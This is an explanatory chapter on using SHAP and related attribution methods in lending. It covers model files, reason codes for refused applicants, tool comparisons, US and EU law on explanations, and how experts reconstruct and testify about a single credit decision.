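A supervisor examining a lender wants to know how its model behaves and who has tested it. SHAP values can help here, and the supervisor needs to see them averaged over many decisions, along with the settings that produced them. They can also help explain a refusal to an applicant, who needs a few accurate sentences giving the reasons for that one decision.

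### The model file

In April 2026, the US banking agencies replaced the guidance on model risk that they had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes an effective model inventory as one with enough information to understand each model's risks, but lets the bank decide what to include. It mentions explanation methods only in passing, stating that for some models "interpretability measures" may be a more practical check than evaluating the underlying theory.

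The guidance is not binding, and examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it, though they can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative or agentic AI, so a bank that scored applicants with a chatbot would have to choose its own controls. The accompanying bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinds 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

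Without an official template, a reasonable standard is that the file lets an outside analyst repeat the explanations and find where they fail. The last column below uses the toy lender and the 200 applicants from the bias example.

| Part of the file | What it contains | Toy lender |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and decision rule | What the score estimates, the cut-off, who chose it, and any rules outside the model | Risk score; refusal at 50 or more |
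| Model and data | Version, inputs, training data, and fields collected but not used | Debt and late payments; job tenure not used |
| Performance | Predictions compared with what happened, by group and over time | Repayment by approved applicants only |
| Global attributions | Average SHAP values with and without signs, overall and by group | Average size: debt 13.6, late payments 8.8, tenure 0 |
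| Settings | Everything needed to repeat the calculation | All 200 applicants as background, exact interventional values |
| Tests of the explanations | Every check, including the failures | For refused applicants, clearing the debt lowers the score by 40; changing tenure does nothing |
| Limits | Conclusions the attributions do not support | The 13.6 is not the effect of paying off a debt |
| Changes | Each new version, with the tests repeated | None |

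The fourth row shows why one bar chart is not enough. Debt has the larger average when signs are ignored, but late payments account for 7.6 points of the 8-point gap between the two ethnic groups' average scores. A supervisor who received only the unsigned averages would look at the wrong input first.

The Federal Reserve also describes ongoing monitoring as sound practice, but SHAP values can change even when the model has not. For example, if late payments become more common among applicants and the analyst updates the background data, the SHAP value of having a late payment falls. To detect changes in the model, an analyst should therefore use the same background records and test applicants each time, and report results for current applicants separately.

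Banks often buy models from vendors that withhold the code or training data. The agencies still regard validation, by the bank or an outside party, as an important part of managing such a model. If the bank can only query the model, it should record in the file that nobody at the bank has examined the model itself.

### Turning SHAP values into reason codes

US lenders that refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, describe two tasks: finding the features that counted most against the applicant, and translating them into reason codes. Official guidance discourages giving more than four reasons.

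#### Choose a reference group

A feature counts against an applicant only in comparison with other applicants. The guidance allows a lender to compare the applicant with the average for all applicants or with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. It also allows other methods that give substantially similar results. Lower scores are better for the toy lender, so the second group would be its approved applicants with scores closest to 50. The table shows SHAP values for the applicant with both problems, who scores 60.

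| Reference group | Average score | Debt | Late payment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 applicants | 26 | 20 | 14 | Debt |
| The 160 approved applicants | 17.5 | 25 | 17.5 | Debt |
| The 40 approved applicants closest to the cut-off | 30 | 0 | 30 | Late payment |

The 40 people in the last row all have high debt and a clean payment record. The applicant's debt is unremarkable next to theirs, so the late payment is the only reason for the refusal. The guidance permits both comparisons, but they produce different notices for the same person.

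The narrow group is appealing because it shows what separates the applicant from people who were only just approved. But a notice based on the last row would not mention the debt, even though clearing it alone would also have led to approval. Using all approved applicants avoids that omission here. The lender should choose one group before seeing any results, use it for everyone, and record the choice in the model file.

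#### Group, rank and translate

Real credit models often have several inputs that record almost the same thing. Suppose the lender buys a larger model, and a refused applicant's SHAP values, in comparison with approved applicants, are:

| Input | SHAP value | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Debt as a share of income | 9 | Debt |
| Share of card limits in use | 3 | Debt |
| Payments 30 days late | 6 | Late payments |
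| Payments 60 days late | 5 | Late payments |
| Payments 90 days late | 4 | Late payments |
| Recent applications for credit | 7 | Recent applications |
| Job tenure | 2 | Employment |
| Age of oldest account | −8 | Length of credit history |

If the lender ranks single inputs, the first reason is debt as a share of income, and two of the four reasons are about late payments. If it instead adds up the values in each group, late payments come first with 15 points, followed by debt with 12 and recent applications with 7. Blattner and colleagues report that lenders often group inputs this way even for older, simpler models.

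Adding values is convenient, but the sum can differ from the value SHAP would assign to the group as a single feature. Suppose three problems raise the score by 30 points only when all three are present. Each gets 10, so two of them add up to 20. If the analyst treats those two as one feature from the start, the pair gets 15. The file should record which calculation the lender used. It should also list the groups, because a lender could keep an awkward topic out of the top four by splitting it into several small groups.

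The age of the oldest account has a value of −8, so it helped the applicant. A lender that ranked the inputs by size and ignored the sign would put it second and tell the applicant that a long credit history was a reason for refusal. Some of the commercial tools that Blattner and colleagues tested rank features this way.

The final step is to word the reasons. Some sample reasons in Regulation B, the US rule on credit applications, name a problem, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", while others name only a topic, such as "Length of employment". A lender doesn't have to say whether a value was too high or too low, but a specific reason is more useful to the applicant, who can check "two payments more than 60 days late" against bank statements more easily than "credit history". Job tenure, with 2 points, is probably too minor to include just to make up a fourth reason.

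SHAP values for the score also miss any rule that the lender applies outside the model. If the lender refuses everyone with a bankruptcy on file, the bankruptcy is the reason for the refusal, whatever the score was. Before sending the notice, the lender can clear each item named in it from the applicant's file and rerun the model to find any reason that has no effect on the score.

### FinRegLab's comparison of explanation tools

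Blattner and colleagues ran the most thorough public test of these methods for credit notices, with the non-profit research organisation FinRegLab. The test covers SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and the tools of seven companies: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures how much the model's accuracy changes. It describes the model as a whole, and the researchers did not use it in the tests of individual refusals.

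The researchers trained models on US credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017. The simpler models included a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating a probability. The complex ones, built from decision trees or a neural network, used hundreds of features. The researchers then selected 3,000 applicants whose chance of default was above 10 per cent according to the main tree model, and treated them as refused. They used each tool to identify four features behind each refusal.

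Nobody knew the correct four features, so the researchers measured fidelity indirectly. In one test, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values for the four named features. If the model would approve this "neighbour", something other than the four features must have mattered. In the other test, they improved the four features and counted how many applicants the model then approved. They repeated both tests with four randomly chosen features.

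| Four features chosen by | Logistic regression: neighbours approved | Logistic regression: applicants approved after improvement | Complex models: neighbours approved | Complex models: applicants approved after improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, keeping the sign | 9% | 9% | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 18% | 16% | 28% | 3% |
| Chance | 27% | 2% | 33% | 2% |

A good explanation has a low percentage of approved neighbours and a high figure for improvement. On the complex models, SHAP with signs did far better than chance, while LIME did only slightly better. One LIME tool did worse than chance, with 42 per cent of neighbours approved. On the logistic regression, LIME did better than SHAP in the improvement test.

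The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the methods. Two of the three LIME tools ranked features by size and ignored the sign, which also made SHAP's results worse. When SHAP tools ranked by size on the complex models, about a fifth of the neighbours were approved. The safest conclusion is that lenders should keep the sign. Whether a tool was free or commercial made little difference.

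Applicants cannot rely on a list of reasons for refusal to learn how to get a loan. Even with the best tool, improving four features won approval for only 15 per cent of the refused applicants on the complex models, compared with 32 per cent on the logistic regression. Blattner and colleagues point out that complex models give each feature little weight, and that some applicants were far from the cut-off. They also asked the companies to find a realistic path to approval within a year. For the complex models, the proposed changes often failed to reverse the refusal unless they were very numerous or impractically large.

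To measure consistency, the researchers counted how many of the four features two tools had in common for the same applicant and model.

| Pairs of tools | Logistic regression | Complex models | Complex models, after grouping features by description |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, keeping the sign | 2.4 of 4 | 1.8 of 4 | 2.3 of 4 |
| LIME | 1.1 of 4 | 0.3 of 4 | 1.5 of 4 |

Grouping features resolves some of the disagreement, because different tools often pick different versions of the same fact. But broad groups can make agreement too easy, since almost any method can agree on a reason as vague as "something about your credit cards." When the researchers sorted the logistic regression's features into only four product types, such as mortgages and credit cards, the LIME tools shared 3.6 of four reasons and the SHAP tools with signs shared 3.2.

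The lender's choice of model affected the reasons even more than its choice of tool. For the same applicant, the reasons that SHAP with signs gave for the tree model and for the complex neural network overlapped by only 30 per cent. The two models may have learned different patterns, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But it means that a lender that replaces its model can't reuse the old model's reasons.

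The study's models had not gone through the revisions that a working credit model would. The data provider also hid the names of some features, so nobody could test the translation of features into reason codes. The results support using signed SHAP values to choose the features, but they provide no evidence that applicants receive accurate or understandable notices.

### Finding a less discriminatory model

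Several of the tools could also identify features that accounted for much of the gap between groups. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), a shorter paper from the same project, tested whether dropping those features produces a fairer model.

One of their measures was the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. The toy lender approves 70 per cent of group B and 90 per cent of group A, so its ratio is 0.78. Another measure divides the gap between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation of all scores. For the toy lender, this is 8/18.5, or 0.43.

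Dropping the few features that the companies had flagged did not significantly improve fairness, and it made the models much less accurate. This is unsurprising because the models had hundreds of correlated features, and those that remain can carry the same information. Automated searches did better. One trained the model both to be accurate and to keep the gap between groups small. Changing the weight on each goal produced a range of models to choose from. Another search tried many combinations of features and settings without using group membership, and left a separate team to compare the results for fairness.

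An auditor can therefore use attribution to describe where a gap comes from, but shouldn't assume that removing the top feature will close it. A lender that says no fairer model exists should show that it searched for one. Trying to find one by dropping three features, without success, is weak evidence of a search.

### US law on reasons and on unequal outcomes

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, issued two circulars on how to do this. In Circular 2022-03, on complex algorithms, it reminded lenders to validate explanation methods that only approximate a model, as Blattner and colleagues describe. Circular 2023-03 covered the use of sample reasons. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* records that the bureau withdrew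 both circulars on 12 May 2025.

The duty to give reasons still applies, although the CFPB has withdrawn its interpretation of it. The CFPB's April 2026 rule did not remove the duty either. Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) lists changes to disparate impact, the ban on discouraging applicants and special lending programmes, but none to the duty to give reasons.

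Whether an attribution satisfies that duty is debatable. The regulation doesn't prescribe a method, so it doesn't rule attributions out. The legal scholars Selbst and Barocas, whom Blattner and colleagues quote, read the law as requiring the facts relevant to a decision but not a description of the decision-making rules. A signed SHAP ranking supplies such facts. But Blattner and colleagues note that a list of the model's main drivers arguably falls short, since the decision may also rest on rules outside the model. They also warn that compressing hundreds of features into four reasons loses information.

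A lender can base a lawful notice on SHAP values if it has grouped them sensibly, tested them and added any rules applied outside the model, but the raw output alone is not a notice. The lender should not use the conditional version of SHAP here, because it can attribute part of a decision to an input that the model never used, such as the toy applicant's job tenure, which would make the stated reason false.

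The April rule made a bigger difference to bias audits. Disparate-impact liability applies to a practice that harms one group more than others without a legitimate business reason, even if nobody intended the harm. Under the rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise such claims. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability.

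The rule may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over it on 29 October 2026. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, describes the lawsuit in a press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second case against the rule.

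Some states are moving in the opposite direction. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

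For the toy lender, refusing 30 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other is no longer enough for a claim under Regulation B, but it might be enough under state law. An auditor should still measure the gap and record where and when the lender made each decision.

### What the EU's highest court requires

European law gives people a right to an explanation of automated credit decisions. Case C-203/22 arose after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed the customer's credit standing automatically and found it insufficient. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it.

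*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, states that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because people can't be expected to understand it. The court suggested it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

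A SHAP chart provides only part of this. It shows which data mattered and in which direction, but the SHAP value of 20 for the toy applicant's late payment doesn't show that the applicant would have been approved without it. The court's suggestion is a counterfactual test, which the lender has to run separately.

The lender would give this applicant a better explanation by saying that it used the debts and the payment record but not job tenure, that the score was 60, and that it refuses anyone who reaches 50. It would add that without the late payment, the score would have been 30 and the lender would have approved the loan. If the late payment belongs to somebody else, the applicant would then know what to dispute. For a model with hundreds of inputs, SHAP can help the lender choose which changes to test and report.

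Even this may not be enough for a successful challenge. A clear list of the data used helps an applicant find a false entry or a missing fact. But Freiesleben and colleagues also accept a third ground for reversal, disagreement among equally good models, and no explanation of a single model can reveal that disagreement.

The court also limited the use of trade secrets as a defence. A company that considers part of the explanation secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A lender should therefore be able to produce its model file on request, even if the applicant never sees all of it.

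### The AI Act and Article 86

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system has a separate right to ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

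In July 2026, the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The postponed duties include the technical documentation that developers must prepare for supervisors.

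The amended text, reproduced in *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, sets a general starting date of 2 August 2026, with exceptions. Article 86 is not one of them, so formally it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify a credit model as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The more natural reading is that applicants cannot use Article 86 before then. An applicant could argue that Article 86 already covers credit models because the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and a court may have to decide.

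According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems on the market before December 2027 have to meet the high-risk requirements only if somebody substantially modifies them after that date. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include welfare models like those in Rotterdam and Denmark, must comply by 2 August 2030. Until then, people affected by automated decisions will mainly have to rely on the GDPR.

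The Omnibus also helps with the lack of demographic data, which the agency in the Danish investigation said it did not have and which blocked that investigation. A new Article 4a allows organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. They must first consider whether synthetic or anonymised data would be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The article does not require organisations to carry out these checks.

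An attribution alone is unlikely to satisfy Article 86. It can identify some of the main elements of a decision, but it does not describe the system's role in the procedure. The applicant also needs to know whether the score determined the outcome or only informed an employee's decision, what the cut-off was, and whether anyone reviewed the file.

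## Reconstructing one decision in a legal investigation

A dispute about one refusal concerns a past event: what a particular model version did with a particular file on a particular day. The investigator should:

1. Preserve the model, the applicant's data and everything else that affected the result.
2. Replay the decision and compare the new score with the recorded one.
3. Run attributions, with recorded settings, to find the entries worth testing.
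4. Change those entries, separately and together, and rerun the model.
5. Report the results with the other possible explanations and the remaining uncertainty.

### Preserving and replaying the decision

Preservation is urgent because lenders retrain their models and computer systems overwrite old logs.

| Material to preserve | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model file, with its version number and dates of use | The investigator may explain a different model |
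| The applicant's data as the lender received them, including that day's credit report | Nobody can tell whether an entry was false then or changed later |
| Preprocessing code, which turns raw data into the model's inputs | The same file may produce different inputs |
| Cut-off and any rules outside the model | The score can't be linked to a decision |
| Logs of inputs, scores, times and versions | There is nothing to compare the replay with |
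| Staff notes and overrides | The investigator may blame the model for a person's decision |
| Background data and settings for any explanation already given | Nobody can repeat that explanation |

The investigator should compute a cryptographic hash of each file on receiving it, and work on copies. A hash is a short string that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file, so both sides can later confirm they analysed the same material.

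The replay should start from the raw data. Suppose the toy lender marks debt as high when repayments exceed 40 per cent of income. An applicant earns 3,000 a month and repays 600, which is 20 per cent. If the preprocessing code treats the 3,000 as annual income, it will mark the debt as high. An investigator who starts from the processed inputs will reproduce the lender's score exactly and miss the error.

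One matching score is weak evidence that the lender supplied the right version of the model. If the wrong version would change the scores of only 5 per cent of files, a single replay has a 95 per cent chance of matching anyway. The chance that 100 randomly chosen files all match is 0.6 per cent, so the investigator should also replay other decisions logged at about the same time.

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so an investigator needs to replay the decision several times. If the model recommends refusal in 14 of 20 replays, the investigator should report that frequency, along with the full prompt, the sampling settings and the results of any database queries.

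### But-for causes in the loan case

Suppose the replay returns the recorded score of 60. With an applicant who has neither problem as the baseline, SHAP attributes 30 points to the debt and 20 to the late payment. The investigator then changes the file and reruns the same version of the model.

| Change to the file | Score | Decision at a cut-off of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | Refuse |
| Clear the debt | 20 | Approve |
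| Clear the late payment | 30 | Approve |
| Clear both | 10 | Approve |
| Change job tenure | 60 | Refuse |

Lawyers call something a but-for cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Both the debt and the late payment are but-for causes of the refusal, because removing either one brings the score below 50. Attributions of 30 for the debt and 20 for the late payment therefore don't make the debt "60 per cent of the cause".

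Whether each problem is a but-for cause of the refusal depends on the cut-off, even though the score and the attribution do not. At a cut-off of 25, only the debt is a but-for cause. At 15, neither problem alone is a but-for cause, because the other would still be enough for a refusal. Reporting only that finding would be accurate but misleading, so the expert should add that clearing both would have led to approval. Many courts treat each of several sufficient causes as a cause, but whether to do so here is a legal question.

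Counterfactual tests also help when opposing experts choose different reference groups. The lender's expert could compare the applicant with the approved applicants closest to the cut-off and call the late payment the only reason. The applicant's expert could use all applicants and call the debt the main reason. But if they cleared each entry separately and reran the model, both would get scores of 20 and 30.

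The test requires the expert to state which value replaces the disputed entry. That is easy for a yes-or-no field, but "less debt" could mean many amounts. Linked fields must also change together, as they did in the Rotterdam tests.

| The expert may write | The expert may not write |
|---|---|
| "The archived version returned 60, which matches the lender's log." | "The score of 60 was correct." |
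| "Without the late payment, and with nothing else changed, this version would have returned 30, and the lender's rule would have approved the loan." | "The late payment was responsible for 40 per cent of the refusal." |
| "Compared with an applicant who has neither problem, SHAP attributes 30 points to debt and 20 to the late payment." | "Debt was the real reason, and the late payment was secondary." |
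| "Changing job tenure did not change this applicant's score." | "The model treats all groups fairly." |
| "If the late payment belongs to somebody else, the corrected score is 30." | "The applicant would have repaid the loan." |

The report should also cover explanations that the tests did not exclude, such as an employee overriding the score. It should separate uncertainty about the computation from uncertainty about the facts. For example, the expert can be almost certain that the corrected file scores 30 but not know whose late payment it was.

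### If the lender retrained or deleted the model

An explanation of a retrained model does not describe the old decision, even if both models give the applicant the same score. Suppose the toy lender's new formula is:

f = 10 + 45d + 5l

Under the new model, the refused applicant still scores 60. Without the late payment, the score would be 55 and the lender would still refuse. An expert who used the new model would wrongly conclude that the late payment made no difference to the original decision.

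Logs of other decisions can reveal the substitution. The old model gave 30 to applicants with high debt but no late payment, and the new one gives them 55. Logged scores for all four combinations of debt and late payment would be enough to rebuild the toy lender's old model, but a real model with hundreds of inputs has too many combinations for this to work. An expert could fit a surrogate model to the logged scores, but the surrogate might match most of them while using different inputs from the old model.

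If the lender kept the training data, code and random seeds, it may be able to train the old model again. The expert should then check the copy against many logged scores, since a change in software or hardware can produce a different model.

Without the model or a verified copy, nobody can run a counterfactual test on the decision. The applicant can still prove that an entry was false, but not that correcting it would have changed the outcome. The remaining evidence is the logged score, the reasons the lender gave at the time, the lender's documents and its treatment of similar applicants. US federal courts can order measures to cure the harm when a party loses electronic evidence it had a duty to preserve. In general, they may presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable only if the party intended to keep it from its opponent.

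### What justifies reversing a decision

A successful reconstruction shows how the lender reached its decision, but not whether the decision should stand. An odd explanation also proves little about whether it should, as Freiesleben and colleagues show. They trained a decision tree of unlimited depth on the German Credit data and found the refused applicant who needed the smallest change to be approved. That person had asked for 1,344 and would have been approved if they had asked for 1,382. LIME also indicated that a larger request improved the applicant's chances.

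Borrowing slightly more should not make someone a better risk, so the model must be wrong about this application or a similar one. The mistake could be the approval at 1,382, so the conflict alone is not enough reason to overturn the refusal. The tree was also a poor model, because it was right 68 per cent of the time, while calling everyone a good risk would have been right about 70 per cent of the time.

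A simpler example, adapted from one of their proofs, shows how the refusal can be correct. A lender approves anyone whose estimated probability of repayment exceeds 50 per cent, but its model doubles the true probability for risky applicants. An applicant with a true probability of 20 per cent is therefore estimated at 40 per cent and refused, while a very similar applicant with a true probability of 26 per cent is estimated at 52 per cent and approved. The refused applicant can rightly complain of inconsistency, but the lender's mistake was approving the other applicant, whose true probability was also below 50 per cent.

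Freiesleben and colleagues accept three grounds for reversal, each of which needs evidence from beyond the explanation.

An applicant can challenge a rejection by proving that an entry in the file was false and showing that the same model approves the corrected file. This argument assumes that the model is otherwise right, and a lender that relies on the model would struggle to dispute that. To make the argument, applicants need to see the data the lender used and to try a limited number of alternative inputs.

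*Neglected evidence.* The applicant supplies a relevant fact that the model has no field for, such as proof that a bank's computer failure delayed the payment. The applicant then has to show that the fact matters enough, because the lender usually has no model that includes it. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that, if the probabilities are exact, decisions based on more evidence are on average wrong no more often than those based on less. However, the proof gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, so it fails for some cut-offs.

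Suppose a lender requires a probability of repayment above 90 per cent, and every applicant has a probability of 95 per cent. It approves everyone and is wrong about 5 per cent of them. New evidence then separates the applicants into two equal groups, with probabilities of 100 and 90 per cent. The lender now refuses the second group and is wrong about 45 per cent of all applicants. But it is no worse off by its own standard, because a 90 per cent cut-off implies that a default is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, so 5 defaults are as bad as 45 wrongful refusals.

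The lender's training process could have produced many models that have similar accuracy but disagree about this applicant. If 100 such models assessed the applicant and 30 approved, at least 30 of the models would be wrong, because either the 30 approvals or the 70 refusals must be incorrect.

That figure is the risk of picking a wrong model at random, not the probability that this refusal was wrong. If refusal is correct, the lender's model was right, however many others disagreed. The disagreement is a good reason for a person to review the file, but a weaker ground for automatic reversal than a proven false entry. The models should also be chosen at random, without reference to the applicant, so that neither side can select those that favour it.

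Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to all this evidence. Article 22 includes a right to contest decisions based solely on automated processing, and in the 2023 SCHUFA case the EU's highest court interpreted "decision" broadly for credit scoring. A right to see how other possible models would have decided goes well beyond what the court required in case C-203/22. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training several models and letting applicants query them could be costly and expose trade secrets.

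### When the explainer has a stake in the result

A lender that expects an applicant to challenge its decision has little reason to give the most revealing explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, by Bordt, Finck and colleagues, contrasts these disputes with cooperative work like debugging, where everyone wants to find the fault. Someone who explains decisions to the same people for years also has a reputation to protect, but this may constrain a lender less when a refused applicant receives only one explanation.

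The lender needn't falsify anything, because it can choose among many defensible explanations:

- It can choose the method and its settings. For each person in the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations of a single model.
- It can choose among similar models. On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, yet their SHAP values differed for a case on which they agreed.
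- It can choose the reference data. In a constructed example with two population groups, using one group instead of everyone as the reference moved almost all the credit from one feature to another.

Suppose the real applicants with high debt are exactly those with short job tenure. A dishonest lender could then go further and replace debt with short tenure in the toy formula without changing any real applicant's score. SHAP would now attribute debt's 30 points to tenure when comparing the applicant with someone who has long tenure and neither problem. A counterfactual test that changed only the debt entry would also find no effect. The investigator should therefore test entries that usually occur together both individually and as a group.

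Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly. They argue that even full access to the code and training data would not identify one correct explanation, because there is no single true reason for a complicated model's decision.

This is a strong argument against accepting the lender's own SHAP chart as evidence, but a weaker one against attributions that the examiner runs. An examiner facing hundreds of inputs needs a way to choose what to test, and attribution can provide a shortlist. Bordt and colleagues allow that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, and say that what matters is who designs and runs them.

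A court can also limit each side's choices by requiring the archived model, having the experts agree on a method and reference group before anyone sees results, and asking for results for every reasonable alternative. The experts may still disagree about how to divide 50 points between debt and the late payment, but there is only one answer to the narrower question of whether the archived model would have approved the file without the late payment.

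Applicants without a lawyer or access to the model may have nothing but the lender's explanation, and they can safely use it only as a list of entries to check. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict.

### Rule 702 and Daubert

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony:

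- will help the judge or jury;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods;
- applies them reliably to the case.

The Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* lists questions that judges can use to assess a method, and the answers for attribution methods are mixed.

| Daubert question | Answer for LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM |
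|---|---|
| Can people test the method, and have they? | Yes, including on models whose dependence is known |
| Has it been through peer review and publication? | Yes, and so has much of the criticism |
| Does it have a known error rate? | Reruns measure sampling error, but there is no general rate for finding "the reason" |
| Do standards control its use? | No agreed standard fixes the reference, kernel width or number of samples |
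| Do experts generally accept it? | They use it widely, but disagree about what it proves |

The same SHAP calculation may therefore be reliable evidence for one claim and not for another. An expert who has the archived model and states the reference can defend the claim that debt accounts for 30 of the 50 points. The claim that debt was the true reason for the refusal is much harder to defend, because SHAP doesn't measure that. If the expert generalises from one applicant to others, an opposing lawyer can also cite the theorems on how little some explanations reveal about other cases.

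If the lender offers the score of 60 to prove that the applicant was a bad risk, it has to show that its model predicts defaults well. That isn't necessary when the applicant offers the score to prove what the lender did, but the model version and the file have to be authentic.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 already applies when a testifying expert relies on AI, as Furman (2026) notes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Which rule applies is less clear when nobody testifies as an expert, for example when a technician presents a facial-recognition match without knowing how the system works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standards to such evidence.

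In August 2025, the committee published a version for comment that covered "machine-generated" evidence, a term most commentators considered too broad. The law firm Proskauer reports objections that the term could cover routine location data and surveillance footage, and that the cost of experts would hurt parties with little money. The Department of Justice thought Rule 702 was already sufficient.

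In May 2026, the committee revised the draft to cover only artificial intelligence. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would allow other proof in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying note tells courts to consider whether:

- the training data represent the population in the case;
- anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
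- the system's records allow someone to reproduce or audit the output;
- independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it.

The note says courts should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. An expert could overcome this by describing the training and presenting validation studies that show a low error rate. An attribution would be a poor substitute for those studies because it can perfectly describe an inaccurate model.

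It is unclear whether the revised rule would cover a SHAP chart that a loan officer printed from a vendor's dashboard. The draft defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, whereas SHAP calculates how much each input contributed to such an output. The earlier wording, "machine-generated", would have covered the chart more clearly.

In June 2026, the committee that oversees changes to the federal rules returned proposed Rule 707 for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The evidence committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes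 officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The delay matters little to an expert who testifies about an attribution. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that existing rules already require experts to show that their AI tools are reliable (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). He sees the gap in the rules for testimony by non-experts.

Ontario is also preparing rules. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the draft would let a court require a party to identify the AI system, its training data, its inputs and prompts, and evidence that it is reliable. Prompts matter because their wording can change the result. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee behind the draft, gives the example of asking an AI to compare a worker with colleagues on "productivity" or on "lack of productivity".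 Judges could not routinely force a party to disclose its prompts, but could exclude the evidence if the party refused. An expert who uses a language model to interpret a SHAP chart should therefore save the prompts and check the answer against the numbers.

### Few judgments, and a comparison with digital forensics

Published judgments that weigh a SHAP or LIME analysis are hard to find, so the application of Rule 702 above is a forecast based on general principles. The closest available search concerned generative AI. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), a witness reported finding no case, as of January 2026, in which a party had tried to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. But reported decisions may understate how often this happens. Furman records that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties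 are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

In digital forensics, the examination of computers and data for evidence, researchers have applied SHAP and LIME to classifiers that flag malicious software, network intrusions and manipulated images. If a classifier flags a program and SHAP attributes the result mostly to a function that records keystrokes, an examiner can open the program and check what that function does. The examiner then relies on the code as evidence and uses the attribution only to explain why they looked there.

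The same applies to the late payment. SHAP can direct the investigator to the entry, but the creditor's records prove whose payment was late. This use of SHAP is easier to defend in court because the records would still support the conclusion if the judge excluded the attribution.

### Product liability in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, changes what an injured person has to prove when evidence is missing or too technical. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, so a patient harmed because an X-ray model missed a collapsed lung could have a claim. Purely financial loss and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves,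 so the directive does not cover a refused loan.

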